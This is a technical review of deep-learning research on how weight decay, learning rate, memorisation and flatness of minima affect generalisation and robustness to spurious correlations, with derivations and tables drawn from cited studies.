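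The closest test of weight decay is *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), which planted a shortcut in CIFAR-10 that agreed with the label in 95% of cases. Across seven strengths of weight decay, accuracy on clean images peaked at about 58%, at strengths between 0.05 and 0.3. Weaker decay let the norm of the weights keep growing, and strengths of 0.5 and above suppressed learning. When the shortcut agreed with the label in every case, the network could fit the training labels without the core feature, and a decay of 0.1 did not make it learn that feature. Clean accuracy was 10.2%, which is about chance level for ten classes.

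The paper interprets the peak as a shift from the shortcut to real features. But clean accuracy, like worst-group accuracy, depends on both the features and the last layer. On CelebA, moderate decay improved worst-group accuracy without improving the features, so the peak here could also come from a change in the last layer alone. Retraining the last layer at each of the seven decay strengths would distinguish between the two explanations.

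## Experiments on training: weight decay, learning rate and memorisation

In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay affects both the size of the weights and how far each training step rotates the weight vector, which is a measure of the effective learning rate. When stronger decay makes such a network more robust, the cause may therefore be a change in the effective learning rate rather than smaller weights.

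### Why rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged

Batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from a layer's outputs and divides the result by their standard deviation. Multiplying the layer's weights $w$ by $c > 0$ multiplies the outputs, their mean and their standard deviation by $c$. The factor cancels, so the loss is scale-invariant, meaning $L(cw) = L(w)$.

For a scale-invariant layer, the L2-penalised loss has no minimum. Halving the weights cuts the penalty to a quarter and changes no outputs, so the penalty favours smaller weights but no particular function.

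The weight decay penalty still limits the function a network can learn through weights that no normalisation layer follows. In a standard ResNet, these include the final linear layer and the learned scale factors in the normalisation layers. To make a ResNet fully scale invariant, D'Angelo and colleagues had to freeze the final layer, remove those scale factors and add normalisation to the connections that bypass blocks of layers.

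### The equilibrium under SGD

Differentiating $L(cw) = L(w)$ gives two facts about the gradient:

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w) = 0, \qquad \nabla L(cw) = \frac1c \nabla L(w).$$

The gradient is at right angles to the weights, so a gradient step always lengthens them. It is also larger when the weights are small. Let $G$ be the length of the batch gradient at $\|w\| = 1$, and treat it as constant. One step of SGD with weight decay then gives

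$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2 + \frac{\eta^2 G^2}{\|w_t\|^2}.$$

For small $\eta\lambda$, decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$ per step. The norm settles when this equals the growth from the gradient, which happens at

$$\|w\|^2 = G\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}.$$

Only the direction of $w$ affects the output. A gradient step has length $\eta G/\|w\|$, so it turns the weights by an angle of about $\eta G/\|w\|^2$. The effective learning rate is therefore

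$$\eta_e = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}.$$

Quadrupling $\lambda$ halves $\|w\|^2$ and doubles the effective learning rate. D'Angelo and colleagues credit the idea of an effective learning rate to van Laarhoven's *L2 regularization versus batch and weight normalization* (2017) and to *Three mechanisms of weight decay regularization* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018).

Reaching this equilibrium takes on the order of $1/(4\eta\lambda)$ steps. With momentum included, that is about 2,500 steps for the strong penalty that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds in 2019, and about 250,000 for the default penalty. Training for 300 epochs takes about 11,000 steps, so networks trained with the default penalty would have stayed far from equilibrium.

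The runs with the strong penalty also used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the default. Over 300 epochs, decay could have shrunk the weights by about two thirds, which would raise the effective learning rate, $\eta/\|w\|^2$, roughly ninefold. It would still have been about a tenth of its default value, unless the gradients greatly enlarged the default networks' weights. A higher effective learning rate therefore probably does not explain the gains under group DRO.

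### Tests on image classifiers

D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25, with and without weight decay. After 250 epochs they set every learning rate to 0.001. All the networks trained with decay ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and thus the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, so the final norm cannot explain the differences in accuracy. Only the runs that started with a large learning rate achieved the best results.

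An experiment on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, combined nine learning rates $\eta$ with ten strengths of weight decay $\lambda$. Settings with the same product $\eta\lambda$ had similar test errors, and the error was lowest at an intermediate value of the product. This agrees with the equilibrium formula, in which the effective learning rate depends on $\eta$ and $\lambda$ only through their product.

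They then kept the weight norm fixed by rescaling the weights of a fully scale-invariant ResNet to length 1 after each step. Each network trained for 100 epochs at one of eight learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005, then at 0.0001. Test error still depended on the first learning rate and was again lowest at an intermediate value.

The effective learning rate strictly applies only to scale-invariant networks, but weight decay combined with a large learning rate also lowered test error in a network without batch normalisation. D'Angelo and colleagues propose a broader explanation. Without decay, the weights of a network that fits all its training data keep growing, and both the loss and the random differences between batch gradients fall towards zero. Decay keeps the loss above zero and maintains this noise.

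They conjecture that the noise acts like an additional penalty of $\eta\sigma^2\|J\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise and $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. As predicted, $\|J\|$ fell steadily as $\eta\lambda$ grew in the Tiny ImageNet experiments. They did not prove the conjecture, and a network whose outputs are less sensitive to its weights does not necessarily depend on the core feature.

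### Tests on language models

D'Angelo and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text for 50,000 steps. Text was hardly ever repeated during training, and the gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 still lowered the final training loss, so its benefit here cannot come from preventing memorisation.

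These models used AdamW, whose steps have a roughly constant length because the optimiser rescales the gradients. The angle of each step is therefore proportional to $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$. D'Angelo and colleagues recorded $\eta/\|w\|$ in the runs with decay, then trained new models without decay, using a learning-rate schedule that reproduced it. The training loss followed the same curve, although the weights had different norms.

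The match held only at full numerical precision. At the lower precision commonly used to save time and memory, the matched runs without decay diverged. Weight decay therefore had a practical benefit that a learning-rate schedule could not provide.

### Large learning rates and spurious features

If weight decay works partly through the learning rate, a higher learning rate alone might also make a network more robust to spurious features. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested this on several datasets in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They trained most networks with ERM at a constant learning rate, without an explicit penalty, until the networks fitted every training example.

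Three of their datasets combine simple images:

- In Colored MNIST, the core feature is a digit's shape and the spurious feature is its colour.
- Double MNIST places a dim digit, which determines the label, beside a brighter one.
- MNIST-CIFAR pairs a CIFAR-10 photograph, the core feature, with a handwritten digit.

The spurious feature disagrees with the label in 2.5% of the training images in the first two datasets and in 10% in the third. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on test images in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

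| Dataset | Worst learning rate | Best learning rate | Best L2 penalty | High learning rate and best L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.3 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 94.3 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 24.3 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| Double MNIST | 88.1 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 97.8 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. An L2 penalty did almost as well as a high learning rate on two datasets and slightly better on the third. Combining the penalty with a high learning rate gave the best results on all three. Most of the differences between the best settings are small, and some may reflect chance or the choice of settings.

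The L2 result differs from those on Waterbirds and CelebA, where strong penalties gave ERM little or no benefit. The data may explain the difference. In the artificial tasks used here, the core feature determines the label perfectly, so a network can fit the minority without memorising anything. Large photographs of birds or faces contain more ambiguous cases.

The penalty also increased the networks' class selectivity, which measures how much more strongly individual neurons respond to one class than to the others. On Colored MNIST, the highest value was 0.87 with an L2 penalty and 0.64 with a high learning rate. Because Barsbey and colleagues measured class selectivity on test images without the spurious correlation, the increase suggests that the penalty changed the features as well as the final layer. But class selectivity does not measure how accurately a new final layer could predict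 the core feature.

The learning rate mattered less when a pretrained image transformer was fine-tuned on CelebA with AdamW. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% across learning rates, compared with the 86.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with group DRO and a strong penalty. Raising the learning rate therefore can't replace group labels on this dataset. The effect of the learning rate also varied with the network. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the worst and best learning rates was about 3 points for a small fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50.

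### Why a large learning rate might help

Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, so it classifies the majority examples correctly and the minority examples wrongly. According to Barsbey and colleagues, a large learning rate makes the scores grow quickly during this phase. The network then misclassifies the minority examples with high confidence, which the logistic loss penalises heavily.

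Suppose 2.5% of the examples are in the minority, with margins of $-k$, while the majority has margins of $k$. The ratio of a minority example's loss to a majority example's is

$$\frac{\ln(1+e^{k})}{\ln(1+e^{-k})} \approx k\,e^{k} \quad\text{for large } k.$$

The minority's share of the total loss rises from about 10% at $k = 1$ to 95% at $k = 5$. At $k = 5$, the network therefore trains almost entirely on the minority, as if someone had reweighted the data.

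In their experiments, the minority's peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with final test accuracy. The benefit of a high initial learning rate also arose early, since on Colored MNIST it remained when they divided the rate by ten after 1,000 steps. The correlation supports their account, but they did not vary the minority's share of the loss while holding the learning rate fixed.

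This explanation conflicts with that of Puli and colleagues, who suggested that large learning rates help by keeping margins nearly equal. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues found that majority and minority losses were closer at low learning rates, the reverse of what Puli and colleagues saw in their best CelebA run.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with weight decay, which limits the scores instead of making them grow. The effect of decay may depend on the layer: in scale-invariant layers it raises the effective learning rate without limiting the scores, while in the final layer it limits them. The L2 penalty could then help by raising the effective learning rate, even though it also limits the scores.

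### Separating the norm from the learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the weight norm on ordinary accuracy and training loss. For image classifiers, they changed the learning rate while holding the norm fixed. They trained language models without weight decay, but at the effective learning rate it would have produced. In both cases, the learning rate accounted for differences that the norm could not explain.

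The experiments on spurious features do not separate the effect of the weight norm from that of the effective learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues held neither fixed when they compared penalties with learning rates. Izmailov and colleagues used the same nominal learning rate across their weight-decay settings, but stronger decay still raises the effective rate in layers with normalisation.

Sagawa and colleagues' regression on fixed Waterbirds features is a partial exception, because the learning rate did not affect its result, but it tested only the final layer. A comparable test of a whole network would train it without weight decay, match the effective learning rate of a run with decay, and compare the two runs' worst-group accuracy. If the accuracies were the same, the effective learning rate would explain the benefit of weight decay.

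### Grokking and the cheaper solution

Grokking provides more direct evidence about how weight decay affects which solution a network learns. A network that groks fits its training data long before it performs well on new examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this delay to two competing mechanisms, or circuits, in the network, one that memorises the training examples and one that computes a general rule.

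The memorising circuit develops first. But if the general circuit can produce the same scores with a smaller weight norm, training can keep lowering the penalised loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. The researchers define a circuit's efficiency as the score it produces for a given weight norm.

They model this as follows. Let $P$ be the norm a circuit needs to produce a score of 1. A score of $s$ then requires a norm of $s^{1/\kappa}P$, where $\kappa$ resembles the number of layers. If the squared norms of the two circuits add up and $\kappa < 2$, the cheapest way to reach a given total score satisfies

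$$\frac{s_{\text{gen}}}{s_{\text{mem}}} = \left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$. With $P_{\text{gen}} = 1$ and $P_{\text{mem}} = 2$, the formula gives the general circuit eight times the score of the memorising one. The general circuit began to grow substantially only around step 2,500 and then took over. With $P_{\text{gen}}$ raised to 4, the general circuit never grew and test loss stayed high.

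The strength of the penalty does not appear in the formula. As long as there is some weight decay, the circuit that needs less weight norm dominates. A memorising circuit needs more norm for every additional training example, while a general rule does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical training set size above which the general rule needs less norm than memorisation.

The experiments used small transformers and the task of adding two numbers modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible inputs. Some networks were trained on random labels to isolate memorisation. Others were trained on large datasets to isolate the general rule, and a check confirmed that more than 95% of their output followed the known trigonometric solution. For a given score, the weight norm rose with the amount of data in the memorising networks and stayed constant in those that had learned the general rule.

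The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues took networks with 100% test accuracy and continued training them on only part of the same data. When that part was smaller than a threshold size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay they tried, as the formula implies, and the result held for most of nine further tasks.

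They expected that some networks trained on datasets near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 training runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled at intermediate test accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed such mixtures but did not require them. The critical size also depended on the starting weights and on whether the network had already learned the rule, so it is not a fixed property of the task.

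The account is incomplete, because grokking can also occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias.

### When the shortcut is cheaper

A network trained on modular addition can either learn the general rule or memorise every example. If the data contain a spurious feature, a network can also use that feature as a shortcut for the majority and memorise only the minority. Varma and colleagues did not test this case, but their reasoning about norm applies to it.

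Suppose that a core feature predicts every label correctly but is faint, so using it requires a squared norm of 25. Memorising an example adds 0.1 to the squared norm if the network uses no shortcut, and 0.4 if it uses a shortcut that gets the example wrong. Using the shortcut adds 1, and the shortcut is wrong for 5% of the $n$ examples.

| Solution | Squared norm | Core rule is cheaper when |
|---|---|---|
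| Core rule | $25$ | – |
| Memorise everything | $0.1n$ | $n > 250$ |
| Shortcut and memorised minority | $1 + 0.02n$ | $n > 1{,}200$ |

The shortcut raises the critical size almost fivefold. Enough data would still favour the core rule, because the number of minority examples grows with the dataset.

But if the core feature is wrong for 20% of the examples, its weight penalty rises to $25 + 0.08n$, and the shortcut has the lower penalty at every dataset size. A network can mix these strategies, but the comparison shows why weight decay can favour the general rule in modular addition and the background in a set of bird pictures.

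### How memorisation removes the pressure to learn

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that once a network has learned the spurious feature, the minority examples provide the main training signal for learning the core feature. If the network memorises those examples, their loss falls to nearly zero and that signal disappears, so the network can keep relying on the spurious feature.

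They illustrate this with a data model adapted from Sagawa and colleagues and Puli and colleagues. Without noise inputs, the classifier first learned the spurious feature, then had to use the core feature to fit the minority examples, and reached perfect test accuracy. With noise inputs, it memorised the minority examples instead and failed on new ones.

Their theorem gives the same two outcomes for linear classifiers when the training set grows and the L2 penalty vanishes. The second outcome occurs if there are enough noise inputs and the spurious feature is large enough. The theorem does not establish whether a stronger penalty would restore the incentive.

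Memorisation does not always have this effect. Barsbey and colleagues' networks fitted every training image at both low and high learning rates, but their robustness differed greatly between the two. Robustness seems to depend on how strongly minority examples influence training before their loss disappears. In a regression example, Bayat and colleagues also found that memorising label noise did little harm when the model had already captured the true relationship.

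Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions on examples that a network has not seen. They train two auxiliary networks on different halves of the data and let each predict the other half. A held-out waterbird over land will often get a high probability of being a landbird, which reveals the shortcut. After calibrating these probabilities against the true labels, MAT adds their logarithms to the main network's scores in the training loss:

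$$\ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

If the held-out probability is 0.1 for the correct class and 0.9 for the other class, the shift lowers the example's margin by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, so the main network needs a margin larger by that amount to reach the same loss. For large margins, the shift has the same effect as multiplying the example's loss by 9, so its effect should fade as reweighting's does if training continues without a penalty. MAT stops training when worst-group validation accuracy no longer improves.

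The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. In the last row, group DRO uses groups that the auxiliary networks inferred.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | validation only | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| MAT | validation only | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
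| MAT | none | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| Group DRO, inferred groups | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

With validation labels, MAT outperformed ERM on every dataset and roughly matched group DRO with full labels. Average accuracy fell by 6.9 points on Waterbirds and by about 3 on CelebA and MultiNLI, but rose slightly on CivilComments. Without any group labels, group DRO did about as well as MAT on three datasets and better on CivilComments. Much of the gain may therefore come from the held-out predictions, which both methods use, rather than from how MAT changes the loss.

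Bayat and colleagues also estimated how much each Waterbirds image was memorised, using the drop in the predicted probability of its correct label when the image is left out of training. Minority images had higher scores than majority images under ERM, while scores under MAT were lower overall and similar across groups. This matches their argument but does not establish that less memorisation caused the higher accuracy. A network that recognises birds better would also depend less on having been trained on each image.

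## Measurements of sharpness: flat minima, weight decay and shifted data

The evidence for both steps of the flatness argument is weak. In the most direct comparison, weight decay usually made minima sharper, and in several large sets of networks, those at sharper minima did as well on shifted data as those at flatter ones, or better.

### The case for flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that a flat minimum is simpler because it takes less information to describe. If changing a weight by 0.1 hardly affects the loss, one decimal place is enough to record it, whereas a weight at a sharp minimum may need four. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025), the 1997 version of this work showed that searching for flat minima could give the smallest generalisation gap on two-class problems.

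Training with large batches tends to lower test accuracy, and in 2016 Keskar and colleagues found that this loss went with sharper minima in deep networks, as Andriushchenko and colleagues recount. Jiang and colleagues compared more than 10,000 networks and found that sharpness measures correlated best with generalisation. Both results are correlations, and changing the batch size affects more than sharpness.

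### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that one can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function that the network computes. A model with two weights, $f(x) = abx$, is enough to show this. Take a single training example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ fits the example perfectly, and the matrix of second derivatives there is

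$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $a^2 + b^2$. At $a = b = 1$ the largest curvature is 2. Multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 raises it to 100.01, although both models compute $f(x) = x$ for every input. Increasing $b$ by 0.1 now moves the output from 1 to 2, where before it moved the output only to 1.1.

In this model the largest curvature equals the squared norm of the weights. Weight decay would therefore favour $a = b = 1$, one of the flattest minima, without changing the function.

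Normalisation layers reverse the relationship. For a scale-invariant loss, differentiating $L(cw) = L(w)$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2 L(cw) = \frac{1}{c^2}\nabla^2 L(w).$$

Halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Weight decay may have shrunk the weights by two thirds in the strongly penalised Waterbirds runs, which would raise the curvature ninefold without changing any predictions. A smaller norm can therefore make the same function look flatter or sharper, depending on the architecture.

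### Measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers responded with measures that are unaffected by this kind of rescaling. Three of them matter here.

The Fisher–Rao norm, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the gradient of each example's loss $\ell_i$:

$$\text{FR}(w) = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(w\cdot\nabla \ell_i(w)\big)^2}.$$

The product $w\cdot\nabla\ell_i$ is the rate at which the loss of example $i$ changes when all weights grow by the same percentage. Dividing one layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the next layer's by 10 leaves this product unchanged.

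Relative flatness (Petzka and colleagues, 2021) looks only at the final layer. If $w_s$ is the weight vector for class $s$, and $H_{s,s'}$ is the block of second derivatives of the loss with respect to $w_s$ and $w_{s'}$, it is

$$\kappa(w) = \sum_{s,s'} (w_s\cdot w_{s'})\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. Treating $a$ as the final layer of the two-weight model gives $\kappa = a^2b^2 = 1$ at every perfect fit.

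Adaptive sharpness (Kwon and colleagues, 2021) changes each weight in proportion to its size:

$$S^{\text{ad}}_\rho(w) = \max_{\|\epsilon/|w|\,\|\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w),$$

where the division is weight by weight. Near a minimum and for small $\rho$, this is $\rho^2/2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $H_{ij}|w_i||w_j|$. In the two-weight model every entry of that matrix is 1 at a perfect fit, so the eigenvalue is 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$.

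All three measures still depend on the size of the scores. For one example, two classes and a final layer acting on features $h$, relative flatness becomes

$$\kappa = \|h\|^2\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first class. Suppose the network gives the right class a probability of 99%. Doubling the final layer's weights raises this to 99.99%. The squared weight difference grows by a factor of 4, but $p(1-p)$ falls by a factor of 97, so $\kappa$ drops to about a twenty-fourth of its old value. No decision has changed, but the network looks far flatter. Weight decay in the final layer does the reverse.

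Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the same problem for adaptive sharpness, which keeps falling towards zero along with the loss once a network classifies every training example correctly. One remedy they use is to divide the scores by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness.

### Whether weight decay flattens minima

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and vision transformer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They compared a baseline with networks trained using weight decay of 0.0005, data augmentation (random crops and flips), sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima) or combinations of these. They ran each condition ten times, and each run had the same starting weights and order of training data as its counterparts in the other conditions.

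Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error (the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy) and accuracy on images corrupted by noise, compression or altered contrast. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy | Corrupted images | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
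| Baseline | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 67.1 | 0.096 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest network and the least accurate, but the large gains in accuracy came from augmentation and SAM. Weight decay alone doubled the Fisher–Rao norm and left accuracy almost unchanged.

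Weight decay had a small effect here partly because the learning rate was low. Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the comparison at two batch sizes and two learning rates, which changes how much decay a network undergoes. The second column below gives the share of each weight that decay alone would remove over the 100 epochs, calculated from their settings and assuming a constant learning rate. The arrows go from the baseline value to the value with weight decay.

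| Batch size, learning rate | Shrinkage | Accuracy | Corrupted images | Calibration error | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 9% | 72.0 → 72.1 | 58.6 → 58.6 | 0.186 → 0.174 | 0.032 → 0.065 |
| 128, 0.001 | 18% | 76.7 → 76.5 | 63.0 → 62.9 | 0.154 → 0.137 | 0.013 → 0.047 |
| 256, 0.01 | 62% | 83.8 → 83.2 | 70.8 → 68.5 | 0.109 → 0.071 | 0.015 → 0.097 |
| 128, 0.01 | 86% | 85.0 → 87.3 | 72.0 → 71.0 | 0.109 → 0.057 | 0.003 → 0.159 |

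With more weight decay, the Fisher–Rao norm rose more, by a factor of 2 in the first row and about 50 in the last, and calibration improved more. We would expect both changes if decay mainly kept the scores smaller, since smaller scores make a network less overconfident and raise all three sharpness measures. Accuracy improved clearly only in the last row. Accuracy on corrupted images, the closest test here to one on shifted data, did not improve in any row and fell in two.

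Results on the other datasets were similar. On CIFAR-100, weight decay roughly tripled the Fisher–Rao norm and more than halved the calibration error, while accuracy fell from 53.0% to 52.1%. On TinyImageNet, where the networks were pretrained, the sharpness measures conflicted. The Fisher–Rao norm doubled, but the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights fell by more than a quarter. A sharper minimum can also be less accurate. For a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 at the higher learning rate and a batch size of 256, weight decay raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.004 to 5.1 and lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 83.6%.

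The relationship between flatness and accuracy also depended on how the networks differed. For the ResNet-18 baselines with a batch size of 256, the higher learning rate gave a flatter minimum and higher accuracy (83.8%, compared with 72.0%). Adding augmentation also raised accuracy but gave a sharper minimum. Pooling such networks can therefore produce a positive or a negative correlation between flatness and accuracy, as Mason-Williams and colleagues warn.

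They interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two concentric circles of points. Moving the circles closer together made the minima sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly, so a sharp minimum does not necessarily mean memorisation.

A flat minimum does not rule out poor generalisation either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels, the network fitted them all and ended with a relative flatness of 47. The most accurate network in the first table had a value of about 5,100 on the same unaltered images. By this measure, the network that had learned nothing useful was about a hundred times flatter. The Fisher–Rao norm gave the opposite order, with 283 for the random-label network and 5.1 for the other. But it was calculated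 with the true labels, on which the random-label network has a high loss, so it was not measured at that network's minimum.

### Flatness as a requirement for grokking

Han, Adilova and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about flatness in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025). According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, networks in the paper's grokking experiments had more difficulty leaving the memorisation phase when relative flatness was kept from falling during training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiments manipulated relative flatness directly.

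However, they intervened on a simpler stand-in for relative flatness. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives both formulas for a single example. If $W$ contains the final layer's weights, $h$ the features and $p$ the predicted probabilities, the exact value and the proxy are

$$\kappa = \|h\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(W^\top(\mathrm{Diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\big), \qquad B = \|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big).$$

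The proxy is never smaller than $\kappa$, but it can change when the network's predicted probabilities do not. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities and $\kappa$ stay the same. With one feature and two classes whose weights are 1 and −1, the squared norm $\|W\|^2$ is 2. Adding 10 to both weights makes it 202, so $B$ grows 101-fold. Subtracting one class's weights from those of every class, which sets that class's weights to zero, doubles $B$ on average compared with centred weights.

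This matters for training because a penalty on $B$ can push two networks with identical predictions towards different functions. Opazo observed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step. Subtracting the average class weights before calculating $B$ prevented it. In long runs on CIFAR-10, interventions on flatness suppressed generalisation substantially and reversibly, but there was less consistent evidence that they specifically delayed it after memorisation.

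The link with weight decay is also hard to interpret because $B$ contains $\|W\|^2$, so training that keeps $B$ high may also keep the final layer's norm high. Varma and colleagues argue that pressure towards a small norm moves a network from memorising to the general rule. The delay that Han and colleagues found could therefore come from the norm, with no separate effect from flatness. Centring the weights does not rule this out, because the centred proxy still contains a norm.

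### Sharpness and accuracy on shifted data

Grokking concerns test data of the same kind as the training data. For shifted data, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, derived a bound from the worst loss near a solution. Let $L_{\mathcal D}$ be the average training loss over $I$ source domains, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $L_{\mathcal T}$ the expected loss on the new domain. With high probability,

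$$L_{\mathcal T}(w) \;<\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\gamma} L_{\mathcal D}(w+\epsilon) + \frac1I\sum_{i=1}^I \sup_A\big|P_i(A)-P_{\mathcal T}(A)\big| + \text{confidence term}.$$

The first term is low for a flat minimum with low training loss. The second term does not depend on flatness and measures how far the data have shifted. It is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between a set's probability in a source domain and its probability in the new one.

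For a shift like that in Waterbirds, the second term of the bound dominates. If the share of birds on their usual background falls from 95% to 50% and nothing else changes, this term equals 0.45. If the loss is the error rate, a classifier that uses only the background has a training loss of 0.05. Adding 0.45 gives 0.50, exactly its error after the shift, so the bound would allow this failure even if the classifier sat in a perfectly flat minimum. For a perfect bird classifier, the bound would be at least 0.45, although the true error is zero.

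The confidence term further weakens the guarantee. It includes the square root of $d\ln(r/\gamma)/m$, where $d$ is the number of weights, $r$ is the width of the weight space and $m$ is the number of training examples. A ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights. With 10,000 images and $r$ only ten times $\gamma$, the square root alone is about 70, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

Upper bounds on the error, including the one in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, also do not determine how well a sharp solution performs.

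A change in group sizes raises a more basic problem, because a minimum of the training loss need not be a minimum of the test loss. Suppose that 5% of the training examples belong to the minority, and let $g_{\text{maj}}$ and $g_{\text{min}}$ be the gradients of the two groups' average losses. At a minimum of the training loss,

$$0.95\,g_{\text{maj}} + 0.05\,g_{\text{min}} = 0,$$

so $g_{\text{min}} = -19\,g_{\text{maj}}$. On data with equal groups the gradient is then $-9\,g_{\text{maj}}$ instead of zero. The test loss has a slope at this point, and the curvature of the training loss puts no limit on it. If the network fits every training example, both gradients are close to zero. But it may have done so by memorising the minority, and then the training loss around the solution gives little information about new minority examples.

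Opazo found a similar gap in a proof that used relative flatness to certify robustness to altered inputs. The proof treated the gradient as zero for each example, although it was zero only on average. In a counterexample with three training points, the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the certificate allowed.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used adaptive sharpness to test the relationship directly. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, from a weak one, that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too. In one experiment, they used 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with different amounts of weight decay, augmentation and dropout, and measured the models' error on ordinary ImageNet test images and on several shifted versions.

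The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, with and without normalised scores. A negative correlation means that sharper networks tended to make fewer errors. Across all the experiments, which also included fine-tuned image and language models, sharpness correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate. Those settings were associated with better generalisation in some cases and worse in others. Several experiments gave a consistently negative correlation on shifted data, which contradicts both the weak and strong hypotheses.

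The networks in these experiments all had the same architecture and training points, so differences in size or data cannot explain the result. But the experiments relate sharpness to overall error, and a correlation across many networks does not show what effect flattening a particular network would have if nothing else changed.

### SWAD: averaging weights to find flat regions

The best evidence in favour of flatness comes from SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), a training method that averages a network's weights after every step from when the validation loss stops improving until it has clearly risen again. The average tends to lie near the centre of a low-loss region, whereas ordinary training often ends near its edge.

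Cha and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks. In each, a network trains on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and is tested on another, such as sketches. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the unseen domain.

| Benchmark | ERM | SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 46.5 |
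| Average | 63.3 | 66.9 |

The SWAD paper also measured how much the loss on PACS rose on average when the weights were moved a fixed distance in random directions. SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM, SAM and an earlier averaging method. Two methods that improve ordinary accuracy by mixing training images did not help on unseen domains, so better ordinary generalisation alone does not seem to explain SWAD's gains there.

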